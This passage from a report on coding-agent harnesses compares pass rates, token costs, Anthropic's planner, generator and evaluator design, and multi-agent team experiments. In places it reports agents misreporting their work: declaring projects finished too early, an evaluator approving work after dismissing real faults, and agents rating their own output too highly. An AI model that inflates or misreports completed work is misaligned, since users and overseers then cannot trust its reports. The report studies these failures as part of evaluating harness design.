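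The experiment rules out an average difference of more than about 2 points between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent on the larger set. For single models, it rules out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve comparisons. Smaller differences could exist and would matter to some teams, so the experiment doesn't show that harnesses are irrelevant.

### Two large differences in opposite directions

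The other comparisons include a clear exception. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode solved 70.1% of tasks, while Claude Code solved 78.2% and mini-SWE-agent 79.3%.

Much of this deficit seems to come from how OpenCode handled responses that reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. Qwen sometimes reached the limit while still reasoning, and OpenCode didn't prompt it to continue, so the run ended. This happened in 34 runs, of which 33 failed, and in most of them the agent had not changed any files. Claude Code's limit cut off responses in 52 runs, but Claude Code prompted the model to continue, and only one run ended at the limit. Leaving out the tasks on which either harness hit a limit roughly halves OpenCode's deficit, to between 3 and 5 points.

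Liu and Han also tried to fix the problem. On 73 affected tasks, raising OpenCode's limit to 131,000 tokens increased successful runs from 86 to 99 out of 146. Adding Claude Code's prompt to continue raised the pass rate on 41 tasks from 58.5% to 63.4%. Either gain could be due to chance. The cut-off is still the best explanation available, but it doesn't account for the whole gap.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode did best, solving 27 hard tasks in each run, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20, a difference of 14 points. That difference probably overstates OpenCode's advantage, because it was the largest of 21 comparisons on a small set of tasks and shrank to under 2 points on the larger set. Even so, a team that had tested OpenCode only with Qwen3.8-27B would have rejected a harness that worked at least as well as the others with DeepSeek's model.

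### Where the tokens go

Cost varied more than success did. The most expensive harness cost only 8% more per hard task than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. With GLM, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. Claude Code solved 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode solved 36, a difference too small to show that the extra spending helped.

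Most of the cost comes from sending the same text again, because each step includes the conversation so far. If a harness sends a tokens of fixed instructions, each step adds g tokens to the conversation, and the run takes N steps, the total input is roughly

aN + gN²/2

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a run in Claude Code averaged 104 steps and each step added about 1,300 tokens, for a total of about 8.8 million input tokens. Mini-SWE-agent added only about 1,040 tokens per step but took 141 steps, for a total of about 10.4 million. It used the most input despite having the shortest instructions, because the formula squares the number of steps. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the two harnesses took a similar number of steps, so Claude Code used more input because of its longer instructions and fuller history.

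Model developers charge less for repeated text, but the discount varies. DeepSeek charged about 3% of its normal input price and Zhipu about 29%, so a long history costs relatively more with Zhipu's models.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports a much larger difference. Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, once each. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another open-source harness, while the same model's pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points across harnesses. They attribute the gap in tokens mainly to the amount of text per turn, since both harnesses took a similar number of turns.

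The 40-fold figure is hard to believe. With the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose reportedly used about 13,500 tokens per task over 18 turns. That is 750 tokens a turn, less than mini-SWE-agent's instructions alone. An agent that sends its instructions and history with every turn can't use so little, so Goose's count probably leaves out most of the repeated text. Vats and Golev list differences in counting as one possible cause but consider the ratio robust. OpenCode may well use more tokens than Goose, but the size of the difference is unclear from these counts.

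Newer releases of a harness can also use more tokens. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding harness, with the same model on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, running each task twice. The pass rate averaged 30.5%, with no significant upward trend. Token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest, because the initial prompt grew by 8% and runs took 18% more turns.

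In one case, token use rose 52% in a day, from version 0.1.4 to version 0.1.5, while the share of tasks solved stayed at 26%. The developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the harness presents tool output to the model. Every change had passed the project's automated checks, which tested whether the software ran but not how much work the agent did.

All this development may still have been useful, since many changes to a harness concern things a bug-fixing benchmark can't measure, such as the interface. The ten-minute limit per task may also have hurt the later releases, because their agents took more turns. But a team that updates its harness automatically could see its bill suddenly rise by half and would probably think the model was the cause.

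### Why other studies found larger gaps

The gap between the best and worst harness tends to grow with the number of harnesses compared, even if they are all equally good, just as the highest and lowest of seven dice rolls tend to be further apart than those of three. The last column of the table estimates the average gap from chance alone, assuming that 14% of outcomes change between two runs.

| Study | Harnesses | Tasks and runs | Gap for each model, in points | Gap expected by chance |
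|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vats and Golev | 3 | 50, once | 2 to 8 | about 6 |
| Liu and Han, larger set | 3 | up to 445, mostly once | 2 to 9 | about 2 |
| Dan and colleagues | 3 | 642, once | 1 to 8 | about 2 |
| Yao and colleagues, revised | 7 | 274, once | 5 to 39 | about 4 |
| Zheng and colleagues, revised | 7 | 350, three times | 10 to 24 | about 2 |

The estimates are rough, particularly for Yao and colleagues, who give partial credit for unfinished work. These estimates suggest that chance could explain everything Vats and Golev found about pass rates, but not the gaps of 20 points or more, which come from a few poor combinations.

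In the revised *Claw-SWE-Bench*, the largest gap between harnesses is 24.3 points, on Qwen 3.6-flash. GenericAgent, a harness designed to use few tokens, scored lowest. Without it and a second harness derived from it, the gaps on the three models fall to 4, 6 and 10 points. GenericAgent was much cheaper with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, solving 71.5% of tasks for $12, while the best harness, Hermes Agent, solved 81.7% for $36. Hermes came first on all three models, about 2 points ahead of the next harness each time. That is some evidence that one harness can be better in general, although the lead is small.

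*Harness-Bench* covers office work as well as programming. Its revised version finds gaps between harnesses of 5 to 9.5 points for nine models and 39.2 points for the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B. Two of the seven harnesses, Goose and Nanobot, account for almost all of the large gap. Yao and colleagues trace it partly to how the model selected tools in those harnesses. Stronger models' scores generally varied less across harnesses.

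They also tested how much a team would gain by choosing the best harness for each model, making the choice on some tasks and measuring the result on others. Compared with using one harness for every model, this raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points but barely changed the average score. This number is more useful to someone choosing a harness than the gap between the best and worst, since few people would keep using the worst.

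Part of a gap can also come from how the researchers connected a harness to the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues compared two adapters for OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent harness, using the same model. With the basic adapter, the model had to write its changes as a patch in a strict text format. One wrong line number could make the patch unusable, and the benchmark couldn't apply 69% of them. With the full adapter, the agent edited the files directly and ordinary software produced the patch. The pass rate rose from 19.3% to 71.2%. (In the original version of the study, it rose from 19.1% to 73.4%.)

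This shows that a connection problem can matter far more than any difference between well-connected harnesses. It doesn't directly explain the gaps between harnesses, since all seven used the full adapter in the main comparison. Smaller connection problems are easy to miss. For example, OpenCode normally downloads its search program the first time an agent needs it, which fails without web access. With one Qwen model, the score on the hard tasks was 11 points lower when Liu and Han didn't install the program in advance.

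Dan and colleagues took similar care on SWE-Bench Pro V2, where two harnesses at first failed to install in some test environments. The gap between harnesses was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, a weaker model. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 2.7% for models and 0.3% for harnesses. As in Liu and Han's experiment, token use depended on which model was paired with which harness. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in a harness called Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in every harness.

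### Do short repairs hide what a harness does?

Most of this evidence comes from bug fixes, which may be a poor way to judge harnesses. In a side experiment, Liu and Han removed the command line from Claude Code, so Claude Opus 5 could read and edit files but couldn't run programs or tests. It still solved 34 of the 45 hard tasks, compared with 35 or 36 normally.

In StaminaBench, by contrast, agents lasted much longer when they received test results. The fixes in SWE-bench Verified may be small enough for a strong model to write correctly without testing, or the model may remember some of them, since they have been public for years. Either way, a benchmark on which running code makes almost no difference can't show the value of a harness that organises testing well.

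Context management also matters less on short tasks. With Qwen3.8-27B, mini-SWE-agent exceeded the context window on 11 of the 45 hard tasks. This had little effect on its relative results, because the other two harnesses also failed on eight of the 11. In a project lasting hundreds of steps, a harness without compaction could stop long before finishing the work.

StaminaBench provides limited evidence of this. Given the same detailed test results, GLM-5 lasted almost four times as long in OpenCode as in mini-SWE-agent. This effect is far larger than any in the bug-fixing studies, but it was measured with one model on 20 artificial projects.

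*AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence from long tasks. Agents have 2 to 12 hours to improve a working but slow program or a poorly performing model. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 cut the running time of a calculation from 750 milliseconds to 18 by measuring and editing the code 44 times. Scores run from 0 to 1, and on most tasks, matching a human expert's solution earns 0.5.

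The researchers tested four models in three harnesses on 25 of these tasks. Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.21 in pi-mono and 0.64 in a modified mini-SWE-agent, a difference as large as the gap between many weak and strong models in the main results. Its cost per attempt also rose, from $0.40 to $2.05. GPT-5.4 scored 0.50 in pi-mono and did no better in the modified harness.

The modification was a new set of instructions. Agents in the original mini-SWE-agent tended to submit too early, so Xu and colleagues told them to keep optimising and not to submit their first working version. They didn't give the other harnesses these instructions, so the result reflects persistence and a larger budget more than mini-SWE-agent's design. Adding the same instructions to pi-mono might have closed much of the gap.

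It does suggest why a harness can matter more on such tasks. An agent fixing a bug can stop when the reported problem is gone and the tests pass. An agent speeding up a program has no such stopping point, because the program can always be faster, but the harness's instructions can set one. Building a new application also lacks a clear stopping point, which is one reason Anthropic's experiments with long builds add a separate agent to judge the work.

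A team choosing a harness for ordinary bug fixes can therefore decide mainly on cost and convenience, after checking that runs aren't ending early because of something like a response limit. For longer work, it should compare harnesses on a few of its own projects, with the same instructions and budget for each and at least one rerun. If two runs of the same harness differ as much as runs of different harnesses, the team has no reason yet to pay for the more expensive harness.

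## Building whole applications: Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

An agent asked to build a whole application from one sentence has to decide what to build and when to stop, with no failing test to fix or older program to copy. Since 2025, developers at Anthropic have built a series of harnesses for this problem, adding parts where the current model was weak and removing some of them when a later model could work without them.

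### One feature per session

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes the first version, from November 2025, and the failures that led to it. Agents told to build a copy of the claude.ai chat website often tried to write everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. The agent in the next session then had to guess what had been done. Later in a project, an agent would see how much of the program already existed and declare the job done.

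The new harness began with an initialiser, an agent that ran once. It expanded the request into a list of more than 200 features, with steps for testing each one, and marked every feature as failing. For the "New Chat" button, for example, the steps included checking that a new conversation appeared in the sidebar. The initialiser also wrote a script to start the program, opened a progress log and saved the first version in Git.

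A coding agent did the rest, starting each session with an empty context. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), who work at Anthropic, describe its routine in the talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*. The agent read the log, started the program and confirmed that it still worked. Then it picked one failing feature, built it and tested it in a browser. If it worked, the agent saved the code and marked the feature as passing. An agent was unlikely to conclude that the project was finished while 150 features were still marked as failing.

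### Context resets and compaction

The empty context was used because Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost coherence as its context filled and rushed to finish when it estimated that the limit was near. Prithvi Rajasekaran, who developed the later versions at Anthropic, calls this rushing "context anxiety" in *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026).

Compaction didn't stop the agent from hurrying, because the same agent carried on from the summary. A context reset discards the conversation and starts a new agent with a written handover. This removes the cause of the hurrying, but each restart takes time and tokens, and the new agent has only the handover and the project's files to work from. In October 2025 Anthropic suggested that developers using Sonnet 4.5 consider starting with a new context instead of compaction, because the model was very good at working out the state of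 a project from its files.

Suppose an agent spends an hour discovering that an audio library fails in one browser, then replaces it. After compaction, the agent retains this finding only if the summary includes it, and a later compaction may drop it. After a reset, the new agent has the finding only if the handover file includes it. If that file lists only finished features, the agent may install the same library again. Anthropic therefore recommends that progress files include failed approaches and why they failed. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, its hosted agent service also keeps the complete record of a session outside the context window, where the agent can look up what a summary left out.

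Later models made better use of compaction. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports results on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however large its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% in the same set-up. Part of the difference must come from the newer models' greater general ability, but Sonnet 4.5's flat score suggests that its summaries didn't preserve what it needed.

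When Anthropic ran its old harness with Opus 4.5, the model no longer hurried. According to an Anthropic speaker in a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), the resets now slowed the agent down and sometimes discarded stored context that it could have reused. Rajasekaran dropped the resets and used compaction for long sessions.

Anthropic's November post reports that even with compaction, Opus 4.5 could not build a production-quality application from only a general request. Rajasekaran's version dropped the resets but also added parts to handle planning and early stopping, so it doesn't show the effect of removing resets alone. Anthropic's staff disagree about when context anxiety went away. Prabaker attributes it to Opus 4.5 and says it disappeared with Opus 4.6.

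The problem can also return in a newer model, as when Claude Fable 5 occasionally suggests starting a new session or cuts its work short in very long sessions. This happens mostly when the harness shows the model how many tokens remain. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends hiding the count, which is a much smaller change than a reset.

### Agreeing on what "done" means

Rajasekaran's version divided the work among three agents, all running Opus 4.5 and communicating through files. The planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. The specification described what the program should do and its overall technical design but left the details open, because a wrong decision at this point would affect everything built on it. According to Wilson, this had happened in the first version, where the initialiser's long feature list committed later sessions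 to mistaken design decisions.

The generator built the program in stages, one feature at a time. After each stage, the evaluator used Playwright, a browser automation tool, to click through the running program as a user would. It also tested the server and the database, then graded the stage on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below a fixed threshold, the generator received a detailed list of faults and had to try again.

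The generator and evaluator agreed on the tests for each stage before the generator wrote any code for it. The generator proposed what it would build and how to check it. The evaluator objected if the tests were weak or the plan missed something, and they revised the proposal until both accepted it. This turned a general aim, such as letting users draw levels for a game, into specific requirements, such as a tool that fills a rectangle with the selected tile when the user drags the mouse across it. The level editor stage had 27 of these requirements. The requirements gave an open-ended job something like the stopping point that a bug fix has from the start.

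### The game maker

Rajasekaran tested the harness by asking for a program for making simple video games. The one-sentence request mentioned editors for levels and characters and a mode for playing the games. Opus 4.5 built the program twice, once as a single agent and once in the full harness.

The single agent finished in 20 minutes and cost $9. Its editors looked plausible, but when Rajasekaran started a game, the characters appeared but didn't respond to the keyboard. The code connecting them to the game was broken, and nothing on the screen showed where.

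In the harness, the planner turned the same sentence into 16 features in ten stages. It added animation, sound, shareable games and an assistant that designs levels on request. The run took six hours and cost $200, over 20 times as much as the earlier run. This time Rajasekaran could play the game, although the character overlapped with a platform after jumping onto it and later got stuck at a wall too high to jump.

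The evaluator found faults that are easy to miss without using the program. The rectangle tool placed tiles only where the drag began and ended. The Delete key did nothing to a selected object, because the code checked for two stored values and a click set only one.

A third fault was in the server, which had an address ending in "reorder" for changing the order of animation frames. The code listed this address after a more general one that ended in a frame's number. The server used the first address that matched, so it tried to read "reorder" as a number and returned an error. According to Prabaker, this code had passed its unit tests, which check parts of a program separately.

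The game that worked was clearly better than the one that didn't, but two runs are little evidence of how often either method succeeds. Anthropic advises running several trials of each task. The $200 would have paid for 22 attempts by the single agent. If one attempt in ten produced a playable game, the chance of at least one success would be about 90% (1 − 0.9^22). These programs would have had fewer features, and someone would have had to play them all to find one that worked.

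The single agent did not receive the 16-feature specification, so the two runs differed in the task as well as the method. Giving a single agent the same specification and budget would show how much the planning and the evaluator each contributed.

### Why agents overrate their own work

Rajasekaran separated the evaluator from the generator because agents asked to judge their own work tend to praise it, even when a person can see that it is mediocre. The bias is strongest on subjective work such as page design, where the agent's judgment can't be checked with a test.

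One likely cause is that the builder judges its solution with the reasoning that produced it still in its context. Prabaker's team tried showing the evaluator the builder's record, but preferred a structured handover without it because the builder's reasoning can make the evaluator overconfident too. Training may be another cause, if it rewards agents for appearing to finish. A fresh context wouldn't remove that effect, and Rajasekaran found that a separate evaluator still rated another language model's work too highly.

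Without tuning, Claude was a poor tester. It found real faults, then argued that they were unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed unusual cases. Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and changed its instructions to correct them. After several rounds the grades were reasonable, but the evaluator still missed small layout problems and faults in features it hadn't explored thoroughly.

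Rajasekaran found this much easier than making a generator critical of its own work. But it meant the evaluator learned one developer's standards, and the same developer then judged the finished programs. Other users might have noticed different faults. Prabaker also warns that the evaluator's scores aren't very comparable between products or runs, so a rising score is best treated as a sign of progress within one project.

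An earlier experiment with web pages suggests that written criteria help even before the evaluator gives feedback. Rajasekaran gave the generator and the evaluator the same four criteria (coherent design, originality, technical craft and usability) and ran them for 5 to 15 rounds. Pages from the first round were already noticeably better than pages made without the criteria. Some of the harness's benefit therefore came from telling the generator what good work looks like, which a developer could also do in a single agent's prompt with almost no extra effort.

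Later rounds had less predictable effects. Scores generally rose and then levelled off, but Rajasekaran sometimes preferred a page from the middle of a run to the last one. For a Dutch art museum's site, the generator discarded a polished page in the tenth round and built a 3D gallery with doorways between the rooms. Including the phrase "museum quality" in the criteria made the designs more alike.

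### Removing the stages

The harness was slow and expensive, so Rajasekaran tried to simplify it, but at first removed too much at once. The results got worse, and it was hard to tell which missing part was responsible. Rajasekaran then removed one part at a time.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work. With the new model, Rajasekaran removed the stages and let the generator build the whole program in one session. The evaluator tested the program afterwards. Rajasekaran kept the planner because without it the generator started coding immediately and produced a program with fewer features.

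The harness's next test was to build a browser-based music program with tools for composing, recording and mixing songs. The run took about 4 hours and cost $124.70.

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 9 minutes | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 hour 2 minutes | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 7 minutes | $3.09 |
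| Third build | 11 minutes | $5.88 |
| Third evaluation | 10 minutes | $4.06 |

The generator worked coherently for more than two hours without having its work divided into stages, but it left important features unfinished. After the first build, users couldn't move sections of a recording along the timeline, and the instruments had no control panels. After the second, the record button switched on and off but captured no sound. A screenshot would not have shown that the sections couldn't be moved or that the button didn't record.

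The three evaluations cost $10.39, or 8% of the total, and the two later builds to repair the faults the evaluator found cost $42.77. Stopping after the first build would have saved more than $50, but the music program would not have been able to record.

In the final version, Rajasekaran could make a short piece of music just by prompting a built-in agent, which set the tempo, wrote a melody and added drums. The music was poor. Claude can't hear, so the evaluator could check whether the controls worked but not how the result sounded.

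A music program and a game maker are different jobs, so the lower cost doesn't prove that the simpler harness is more efficient. Isolating the effect of the stages would require Opus 4.6 to build the same program several times with them and several times without. The run does show that the stages were no longer essential for a build of this length.

### When an evaluator is worth its cost

Rajasekaran concludes that the evaluator is worth paying for only when the model can't do a task reliably alone. Building the whole game maker was close to the limit of what Opus 4.5 could do reliably alone. Opus 4.6 could handle much more by itself, so the evaluator helped only with the hardest parts of a build.

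A simple calculation shows how this works. Let p be the chance that a build has a serious fault, d the chance that the evaluator finds it, s the amount saved by finding it early, and c the cost of the evaluation. The evaluation pays for itself if

p × d × s > c

An evaluation of the music program cost about $3.50. If the evaluator finds half of all serious faults and finding one early saves $100, it pays for itself when more than 7% of builds have a serious fault. With a better model, only 2% of builds might have one, and the evaluation would be worth only about $1. But if finding a fault early saved $1,000, the evaluation would still be worth about $10. So how long an evaluator remains useful depends on the cost of a mistake as well as on the model.

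### Does every component make up for a weakness?

Rajasekaran concludes from this work that every component of a harness "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own". Developers should test these assumptions because they may be wrong from the start or become wrong when a better model arrives. Context resets and stages, for example, each made up for a specific weakness in the model, and Rajasekaran could remove each one once that weakness had faded.

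The planner fits less well. Rajasekaran told it to be ambitious and to look for places to add AI features, then counted a program with fewer features as worse. A user who wanted a small game-making tool might have preferred the generator's modest plan. A stronger model may plan better, but someone still has to specify how large a program the user wants.

Limits on what an agent can access are a clearer exception, and *Agent Harness Design* treats security boundaries as a continuing job for the harness. A better model can even make a boundary less safe. *Scaling Managed Agents* gives the example of a narrowly limited credential, which protects a system only as long as the agent can't find a harmful use for it. Anthropic therefore keeps credentials out of reach of the code its agents run. Here too, the assumption about the model's weakness becomes outdated, but the remedy is a stronger component.

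### Repeating the test with newer models

Anthropic has since given developers different advice about evaluators for different models. *Prompting Claude Opus 5* recommends removing verification instructions, verifier agents and separate checking steps from older harnesses. Opus 5 checks its own work without being told to, and Anthropic says that removing the extra checks saves tokens "with no loss in quality". For Fable 5, Anthropic recommends regular checks during long runs and says that separate verifiers with a fresh context tend to do better than self-criticism.

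The two recommendations may be compatible. The Fable 5 advice concerns long runs, where undetected mistakes have more time to accumulate and tasks are more likely to be near the limit of the model's ability. But Opus 5 is also meant for long tasks, and neither guide gives figures showing when the extra checks stop being useful. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* tells developers to assume that a technique that names a model was measured only on that model, and to retest it before using it with another.

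Anthropic has also turned the evaluator into a feature of its hosted service, called "outcomes". The user writes a description of success, and a separate grader sends back work that falls short, as Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* explains. The grader can't see the reasoning of the agent that did the work, according to Anthropic's *Outcomes*, so the feature keeps the separation between generator and evaluator that Rajasekaran introduced.

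Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents* reports that in internal tests on generating structured files, the service raised the success rate by up to 10 percentage points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. That pattern supports Rajasekaran's view of where an evaluator helps. But 10 points is the best result, not the average, and the figure comes from an announcement meant to sell the service.

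In the largest removal so far, Anthropic deleted more than 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations, according to its *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). For example, it replaced a rule against writing code comments by default with an instruction to match the surrounding code. It also moved guidance on verification and code review into separate files that the agent opens when it needs them.

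This fits the controlled harness comparisons, in which much longer standing instructions hardly changed the number of bugs fixed. However, "no measurable loss" depends on what the evaluations can measure, and tests of whether code works would not detect worse comments.

Product Compass, an outside observer, confirmed that Anthropic treats models differently. Its *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* reports that the instructions it captured from Claude Code were about 70% shorter for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, while Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 still received the full set. A team that uses a cheaper model for part of its work may therefore need to keep instructions for that model that it can delete for the expensive one.

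The closest thing to an independent repeat of the game-maker test is an anecdote from August, when the programmer Simon Willison had Fable 5 build a complete, working game about thieving raccoons from a single prompt. Willison (2026) reports in *Moonlight & Mayhem (Raccoon Heist by Codex + GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra)* that the same prompt then produced a much better game from GPT-5.6 Sol in a mode that makes heavy use of additional agents. A game is a smaller job than a program for making games, but Fable 5's result suggests that a playable game no longer requires a six-hour run with a separate planner and evaluator. The second result can't show whether the additional agents were worth using, because the model changed too.

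## Several agents working together: what team experiments found

Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator mostly took turns. In other designs, several agents work on the same program at once. This can make a long job faster, but each agent then has information about only part of the work.

The simplest design is a main agent with subagents, which Codex, Claude Code and Moonshot's Kimi Code all offer. The main agent describes a job in a message, and the subagent starts with an empty context and returns only a report. For example, a subagent might open 40 files to find where a program checks passwords, but the main agent receives only the name of the right file. The subagent receives nothing from the earlier conversation except what the main agent includes in the message.

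In a planner-and-worker design, one agent divides the project into tasks and others carry them out. This allows much more parallel work while one agent keeps track of the whole, but every worker does worse work if the planner divides the project badly.

Agents can also work as equals. Each one reads a shared file that lists who is doing what, picks a free task and adds its name. There is no planner to hold them up, but any two agents can get in each other's way. Twenty agents form 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2), whereas a planner with 20 workers has only 20 links to manage.

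Role-playing teams, such as the research systems ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate a software company, with separate agents as programmer, tester and so on. A tester that didn't write the code may notice what the programmer missed, which is also why Anthropic separated its evaluator from its generator. But the system's developer fixes the roles and their order in advance, so even a small job has to go through every role.

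### Cursor's web browser

Cursor tried several of these designs to get agents to write a web browser. Lin describes the experiments in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) and the longer *Towards self-driving codebases*.

A single agent running Claude Opus 4.5 lost track of the work and kept announcing success too early. Lin then had agents of equal rank coordinate through a shared file, which each agent had to lock before changing. Agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it or changed the file without holding it. Twenty agents got about as much done as one to three. Lin replaced the lock with a rule that rejected a change if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This worked better, but the agents still avoided conflict by choosing small, safe changes, and none took on the hard parts of the browser.

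Giving one agent responsibility for the whole project eventually helped. In one version, the lead agent planned, assigned tasks, reviewed code, merged changes and decided when the project was finished. With so many jobs, it began stopping other agents, doing their work itself and declaring the project complete too early. In the final version, the planner writes no code and can hand part of the project to a subplanner. Each worker has its own copy of the repository, which prevents agents from erasing each other's work. That problem spoiled the first run of Bun's port. When a worker finishes, it sends the planner a report that includes its concerns and any departures from the task.

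Lin had also added an integrator, an agent that checked and merged all the changes. With hundreds of workers it became a bottleneck, much like the human reviewers at He and colleagues' company, so Lin removed it. Requiring every change to be free of errors also held up work, because one typo could stop everyone while many agents tried to fix it. The final system allows a small, steady number of errors, and Lin suggests having an agent regularly clean up a separate version for release.

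The agents wrote over a million lines of code in about a week, at a peak of roughly 1,000 commits (saved changes) an hour, but Lin gives no measure of how well the browser displays web pages. Lin also didn't test the designs under equal conditions, switching from Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and rewriting the instructions along the way, and came to think that prompts mattered more than the harness or the model. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) reports that the same team can organise itself quite differently when it repeats a task, so a single run is weak evidence for any design. Lin's explanation of why the team of equal agents failed is more convincing, because misused locks and avoided tasks are specific faults that anyone could look for in another system.

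### One agent or several at the same cost

A team usually uses more tokens than one agent because each member has to read the code for itself. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 tasks with and without subagents. Subagents multiplied token use by 1.4 to 3.3. The share of tasks solved in full rose by up to 2.3 percentage points or fell by up to 11.9, depending on the product.

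Working as a team did not help agents with small repairs. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Codex solved 71% both alone and with a team, while Claude Code fell from 83% alone to 59% with a team, and Kimi Code from 77% to 59%. Some of these losses may come from time limits, because teams spend part of their time organising themselves. In one run, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a tool for processing genetic sequences. After 17.5 minutes, it assigned one or two of the tool's commands to each of 20 subagents and waited for them all to finish, assuming they had two hours. Only two had reported back when time ran out. The main agent never combined or tested the work, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

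Larger jobs give a team more to divide. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) used two benchmarks in which an agent builds a whole program and hidden tests grade it. NL2Repo gives the agent only a written specification of a Python library. ProgramBench also gives it a working copy of the program without the source code, so it can compare its own version with the original. In the team runs, one added sentence allowed Codex to delegate, and it always did, typically to 7 to 10 subagents.

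The table shows the ProgramBench results. The gains are differences in the percentage of hidden tests passed. The last column shows the effect of telling a single agent to try out the original program thoroughly before writing code.

| Model | One agent, 30 random tasks | Team, same tasks | Cost of team | Team's gain, 16 hard tasks | Gain from the instruction, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
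| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 times | 8.8 | 6.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 times | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 times | 2.8 | −1.5 |

On the random tasks, the team's gain is small compared with the variation between runs. With GPT-5.6 Sol, two runs of the same set-up on one task differed by about 7 points on average, and on 10 of the 30 tasks, repeating the comparison changed which set-up scored higher. More than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's 4.7-point gain comes from a single task. Still, the team scored higher overall with all three models.

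At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better. At $3 per ProgramBench task, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed an average of 67.6% of the tests, while the team still had no working program. The team's advantage on NL2Repo was speed. It passed 47% of the tests after five minutes, compared with 17% for the single agent, and finished in 19 minutes instead of 27. NL2Repo tests each module separately, so modules that subagents write in parallel can pass early. ProgramBench tests only the whole program, which can't run until an agent has connected the parts.

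On the hard tasks, the single agent often lost because it stopped too soon. On skeema, a database tool, the agent's own tests passed without connecting to a database. On atlas, another database tool, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the tests alone, 77% with subagents and 75% alone with the extra instruction. Across the hard tasks, subagents added about half a point per extra dollar and the instruction added about two. These averages depend heavily on a few tasks like atlas, since the median gain was only 4.9 points for subagents and 1.3 for the instruction. Both methods had less to improve with GPT-6.1 Sol because it already worked for 67 minutes on its own, compared with 32 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

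Lyu and colleagues then had both set-ups keep working for hours on three hard tasks. The team clearly won at equal cost on only one of them, a program called delta that displays differences between files. On that task, GPT-5.6 Sol working alone had written 7,728 lines in one file, while the team had divided its code among 22 files. On another task, a compiler for the Solidity language, the team finished 20 points behind. Its main agent had added an error check that rejected any text in quotation marks followed by a line break, which occurs in every import line. The agent then ran 27 tests, all on one-line programs.

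Some of the benefit of subagents comes from their clean context, which a single agent can also have. Lyu and colleagues had agents continue from the same half-finished programs. In all six comparisons, an agent whose context they cleared every three hours made faster early progress than one that continued its old conversation. By the end, the agent with the cleared context had done about as well as a new team that had spent the same amount.

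*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results for teams, which outperformed single agents on ProgramBench's 200 tasks at three to seven times the cost. The budgets weren't matched, and the single agent took only about 20 actions per task, so early stopping could explain much of the difference. The gains were largest on easy tasks, whereas Lyu and colleagues found the largest gains on hard ones.

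The more useful result is that a lead agent did as well at half the cost when it used workers only to investigate the original program and make a plan, then wrote and tested the code itself, as when it delegated everything. A team with GPT-5.6 Sol as the lead and the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna as planners kept 47.5% of the gain of an all-Sol team for 13.9% of its extra cost. When Luna wrote the code instead, the team did worse than Sol alone. Delegating the coding worked best on a benchmark that supplied the program's layout in advance, because little planning remained.

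A team is therefore a reasonable choice when finishing sooner is worth several times the price and the parts can be tested separately. A team may also do better on a very long task where a single agent has stopped making progress, but an instruction to keep checking or a restart with an empty context is cheaper to try first. Outside programming, *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that single agents match or beat teams when both have the same number of tokens for reasoning.

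### Problems that nobody owns

In an extra test, Lyu and colleagues had a team of agents write an interpreter for the programming language Lua. The main agent wrote the core, and nine subagents each wrote a standard library. Two of the libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, but no agent provided it. This omission caused 69 of the 76 failures that the single agent's version avoided, and the program would have failed even if each subagent had done its own job well.

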